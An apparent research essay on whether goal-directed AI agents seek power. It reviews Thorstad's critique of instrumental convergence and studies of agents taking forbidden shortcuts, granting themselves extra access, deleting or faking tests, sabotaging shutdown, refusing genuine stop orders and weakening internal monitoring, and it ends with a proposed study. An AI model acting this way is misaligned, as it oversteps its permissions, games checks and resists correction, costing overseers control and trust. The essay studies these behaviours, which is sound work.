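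Whether an agent seeks power also depends on how far ahead its goal extends. If getting administrator access takes an hour and saves ten minutes on each later task, it saves time overall only when more than six tasks follow. An agent whose goal ends with today's task has no reason to spend that hour, however strongly it pursues the task. MacDermott and colleagues' result on pseudo-terminal goals implies that distant aims should detectably affect nearer outcomes, but a short test may not include those outcomes.

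The risk also depends heavily on the goal. An agent that persistently tries to tell its user about problems would score highly, and most users would welcome that persistence.

### What would help and what an agent will do

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom's version of the argument combines. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would increase the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The second doesn't follow from the first, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Fears of an AI takeover require a stronger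 claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that many agents would go so far in pursuing such things that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems showing that, for most ways of assigning values to outcomes, it is better to keep more options open. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one lasting outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we shuffle the values of the four outcomes at random, the best one requires staying on in 75 per cent of cases.

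Thorstad replies with a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. With nine states in Dreamland and three outside, the same counting argument implies that 75 per cent of value assignments favour Dreamland. A sophisticated agent would presumably see that the nine states are much alike, but then we can infer little about shutdown from the number of states either. Thorstad adds that training does not assign values at random, just as someone who helps an old lady across the street did not come close to wanting to rob her.

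The best reply, I think, would be to accept the bank example and ask what holds Thorstad back.

Other goals do, and he acquired them through his upbringing. Developers reward agents largely for finishing tasks, so it is unclear whether agents acquire comparable goals, and whether those goals would hold when breaking a rule would help. Thorstad's evidence that they do comes from conversation. He gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That shows the model understands the rule, but an agent may still break a rule it understands. The reply supports Goal Pursuit on a small scale but gives little support to the catastrophic version, which, as Thorstad rightly says, needs a much stronger argument.

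### Keys and chests

In training, a system may also score highly for a goal it does not have. Thorstad recounts an experiment, published by Lauro Langosco and colleagues in 2022, in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. When they put it in an environment with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

A difference between two policies can go unnoticed in one level and show up in another. Suppose one policy collects a key only if there is a chest left to open, and the other collects every key it can find before opening any chests. In a level with two keys and five chests, both collect two keys and open two chests. Any behavioural measure gives them the same score for opening chests, because they do the same things. In a level with five keys and two chests, the first policy stops after two keys, while the second goes after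 all five and may run out of time before it opens a chest.

Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems train on broader data, and notes that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. That is plausible, but the language model in Arghal and colleagues' maze sometimes fetched a key that opened nothing. A tester can tell the two policies apart only by making keys plentiful, so she must first suspect that keys might be the goal.

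### How often agents take a shortcut

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether agents take useful but forbidden steps in ordinary office work. They gave ten models seven tasks on a simulated computer, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt never mentioned. In one task, the agent had to keep a budget shortfall from slowing down a cloud service. It could scale back services and request an extension, or move credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

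Each model did every task three times in each of eight conditions, which makes 1,680 runs. A program checked the final state of the computer for signs of the shortcut. After two corrections by hand, 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent, counted as taking the shortcut. The table shows how many of the 86 were in each condition, out of 210 runs per condition.

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
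| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, but with a vague policy | 14 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, by far the largest effect, as expected from the argument. Agents also almost stopped using the shortcut when it was permitted but no longer helped, much as a rat stops pressing a lever that no longer brings food. The shortcut was permitted in 18 of the 86 runs, so the agents in those runs broke no rule. When the policy clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route was open, the rate was only 17 in 840, or 2 per cent.

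Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that raising the stakes made no difference, but this is weak evidence against the argument because they raised them only while the official route was open, when agents finished nearly every task anyway. In the simple model, if p is 0.99, raising V from 1 to 10 increases V(1 − p) only from 0.01 to 0.1, and even a modest reluctance to break rules would outweigh that. A better test would raise the stakes and block the official route at the same time.

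Most agents did not take the shortcut even when the route was blocked. In the budget task, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished, while GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut in 168 runs each. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took one in about 17 per cent of their runs, and together accounted for 57 of the 86 cases.

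The records are also relevant to Thorstad's example of GPT-4o. A closer review confirmed that the agent had used the shortcut to complete its task in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of those it had first tried the official route, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document stating the limits before it acted. Opening a document that stated the rule was therefore not enough to stop these agents, although making the rule more prominent helped. In a follow-up that tested the two Gemini models with a blocked route, a policy reminder reduced shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18. Providing an approved way to report the obstacle worked equally well.

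### Agents that kept trying

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for power-seeking among agents that administered a Linux computer. They counted a step as power-seeking if it acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task required. For example, an agent asked to create an account with read-only access might also give itself unrestricted access. Each of seven models worked through a sequence of ten tasks ten times in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 task runs.

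A language model acting as judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82 per cent. Human checkers rejected 11 of them, leaving 40, or 1.4 per cent. The checkers looked at only a sample of the other 2,749 tasks, found no missed cases, and assumed there were none in the rest. If the judge had missed just 1 per cent of them, the true rate would be about 2.4 per cent.

Power-seeking was more common when agents struggled. The judge flagged 8.7 per cent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1 per cent of those that took five or fewer. But longer attempts give agents more opportunities to do something wrong, and the rate per turn was only about twice as high. Nearly half of the flags went to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often started on later tasks in the queue without being told to. Azarm and colleagues think much of this was hallucination rather than strategy.

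Comparing the models is more informative. Grok-4 Fast usually gave up on a hard task after four or five turns. It finished at most 43 per cent of its tasks, and the judge flagged none of them for power-seeking. GPT-5.2 finished up to 75 per cent but was more likely to cheat on the tests that checked its work. After 15 turns trying to set up a server, it deleted the test script. This fits the idea that persistence leads to risky behaviour, but Grok-4 Fast never opened the test files, so it may have lacked the information it needed to cheat.

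Claude Opus 4.6 fits the idea less well. It finished the most tasks, 75 to 81 per cent, with little cheating. When told that it would be terminated if its pass rate fell below 70 per cent, it often went back to repair earlier failures, and its stated reason was the threat. Azarm and colleagues count this as self-preservation, but the model mostly just did more work.

### Resisting shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known experiments on self-preservation. It gave models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would shut down their computer. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when told to allow the shutdown.

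A team at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem straight away. The model complied in 7 per cent of runs without advance instructions, and in 84 per cent when the instructions said to allow a shutdown. It complied in all 1,000 runs when the instructions also said that this took priority over everything else. The rate stayed at 100 per cent when the team told the model that it would be wiped and replaced. The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini. The team concluded that the models had received two conflicting instructions with no clear priority between them, so the experiment was poor evidence of a survival drive.

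Palisade's researchers answered that they had never claimed the models had a survival drive. They too thought the models resisted shutdown mainly to finish the task, though their own clarified wording had not stopped the resistance in every model. A control experiment supports this explanation. When the shutdown request came only after the models had submitted their answers, and staying on no longer served the task, all three complied every time.

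How reassuring this is remains in dispute. If one sentence in the instructions can stop the behaviour, developers can do a lot by stating their priorities clearly. But an agent that resists shutdown in order to complete its task could work out in each new task that staying on is useful, and nobody can list every unwanted step in advance. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accept that ambiguity explains much of the earlier results, and designed their official procedures to reduce it.

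Azarm and colleagues sent agents a security alert that told them to abandon their task and included a code from their original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts, arguing that an attacker must have stolen the code. Refusing a genuine order is a problem whatever the reason, but these refusals may come from caution about who is giving orders rather than from attachment to the task.

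### Does more training for success make it worse?

If strong pursuit of success leads to instrumental behaviour, we might expect training that rewards success to increase it. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning, with rewards based on automatic checks such as whether a maths answer was correct. At 16 points during training, it answered the same 76 questions about scenarios that invited deception, evasion of shutdown and similar conduct.

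A judge model classed 25.0 per cent of answers as instrumental after the first stage of training and 38.2 per cent after the second. The share peaked at 46.1 per cent during reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. For a larger model in the same family, the share was also lower at the end (22.4 per cent) than after the first stage (35.5 per cent). Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct maths and code give a model little reason to acquire resources or deceive anyone.

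This counts against the simple idea that every round of reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to seek power. It is weaker evidence about goal-directedness, because nobody measured that at any of the 16 points. Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The model had to write answers, not act, and a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of answers at the peak, though on 88 per cent at the end. Answers were also limited to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so if later versions reasoned for longer, the judges may sometimes have seen only the start of their reasoning.

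### Playing a part and noticing a test

A model may take a forbidden step because the scenario resembles a story in which a machine rebels. According to Fortune (2026), University of California researchers found that models acted to protect other models from shutdown, and suggested that the models might be copying how people protect one another. If so, the score partly reflects the character that the scenario evokes, and may not predict behaviour in a job that is less like a story. *Instrumental Choices* used deliberately dull office tasks, which may be one reason why its rates were low.

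A model that notices a test can behave better or worse as a result. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 transcripts in which a model clearly wrote about being tested, and the model took no shortcut in 10 of them. In one blocked task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." In the Google DeepMind shutdown experiment, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes took the shutdown message to be part of the puzzle. It considered this possibility in 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs without advance instructions and in 89 per cent of those with advance instructions, though there were fewer of the latter. Neither experiment can detect a model that notices a test but doesn't write about it.

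One way to test an explanation of a model's behaviour is to edit a transcript and see whether the behaviour changes. In 2026, after its models had taken offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions, so a belief that the situation was simulated cannot fully explain what it did.

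### Incidents in real work

Reports from October 2026 describe similar conduct outside staged experiments. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and one later denied it. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that this happened during internal coding work and that OpenAI did not consider these its most severe incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

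These reports show that agents sometimes work around restrictions in real use. They cannot show how often, because they omit the number of tasks that went without incident. The companies also did not publish goal-directedness scores for the agents involved.

### Whose goal is it?

Most of this evidence points to models strongly pursuing assigned goals. Anthropic says that the models in the cybersecurity incidents "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given". OpenAI says its models tend to take unwanted actions without permission "in pursuit of the user's goal". It also found that models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to remember helped, so models that seem to disregard rules may sometimes have forgotten them.

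Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for a different kind of case, in which a model pursues a motivation of its own against the user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human co-worker. To tell the two kinds apart, a tester can check whether the unwanted conduct continues when it no longer helps with the task. Agents that nearly stopped using a shortcut once it was useless seem to have been serving the task, as do models that accepted shutdown once they had submitted their answers. That explanation would fit less well if a model kept copying its own files after the task was over, or when copying them slowed the task down.

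Some cases fall in between. When an agent cannot get a program to work and fakes a result that passes the tests, it fails the user but does what training may have rewarded. GPT-5 mini did this in *SysAdmin* by writing a fake database program that returned the expected outputs. As with the keys and chests, the goals "make the software work" and "make the tests pass" lead to the same behaviour until the task is too hard. The agent pursues a goal it learned in training that neither the user nor the developer intended.

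The distinction matters for prevention because clear instructions and an approved way to report obstacles can restrain an agent that is overzealous about its assignment, but they may be much less effective against a goal that persists across assignments.

### A study that would settle it

To find out whether a high score predicts risky conduct, someone would have to measure both in the same models and allow for differences in capability. Searches in December 2026 found no study that does this. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* found fairly stable differences between models, but its block-stacking tasks gave them no opportunity for misconduct. The studies of shortcuts and power-seeking measured misconduct but not goal-directedness. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI, which built tests from real incidents and found that models that improved on them also behaved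 more safely in use. But those tests measure misconduct directly, so they don't show that a score from harmless tasks would predict it.

A suitable study would begin with harmless tasks in which breaking a rule has no advantage. The researchers would calculate GD from these, choosing tasks in which a little carelessness noticeably lowers the score, so that the best models don't all score close to 1. They would then separately measure whether each model can carry out the shortcuts, which they could test by telling it to do so in a sandbox, and how well it keeps to rules when breaking them has little advantage.

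Finally, they would record how often each model takes forbidden shortcuts, with the permitted route open in half the runs and blocked in the other half, and fit a model such as

log-odds of a shortcut = a + b₁ · GD + b₂ · ability + b₃ · rule-keeping + b₄ · blocked + b₅ · (GD × blocked)

where "blocked" is 1 if the route is blocked and 0 otherwise. The argument from goal-directedness to risk predicts that b₅ is positive, meaning that blocking the route has a larger effect on models with higher GD. The researchers should fix the formula in advance and test it on models and tasks that they did not use to fit it.

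The study would need many models and many runs of each. With ten models, a simple correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With thirty, it must exceed about 0.36. Models from one developer tend to behave alike, as the two Gemini models did, so thirty models may count as far fewer independent cases. *Instrumental Choices* had 21 blocked runs per model, which leaves a margin of error of about 16 percentage points around a rate of 18 per cent. About 370 runs per model would reduce it to 4 points.

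The relation may not be linear either. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes that propensities, unlike capabilities, can be too high as well as too low, and models success as most likely when a propensity lies within the range a task demands. Goal-directedness could work the same way, so that an agent with too little gives up on a hard but permitted task and one with too much bypasses a block to finish a task. The study should therefore include some tasks where the agent should keep trying and others where it should stop and report the problem.

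An experiment on a single model could avoid some of these difficulties, because the model's abilities would stay the same. Encouragement slightly improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's performance at measuring blocks. A tester could give similar encouragement to half the copies of an agent, check on harmless tasks that it raised their GD, and then block the permitted way of completing a task for all the copies. If the encouraged copies took more forbidden shortcuts, that would be direct evidence that stronger pursuit of a task makes an agent more likely to break rules. The tester would also have to check that the copies had not interpreted the encouragement as permission to break them.
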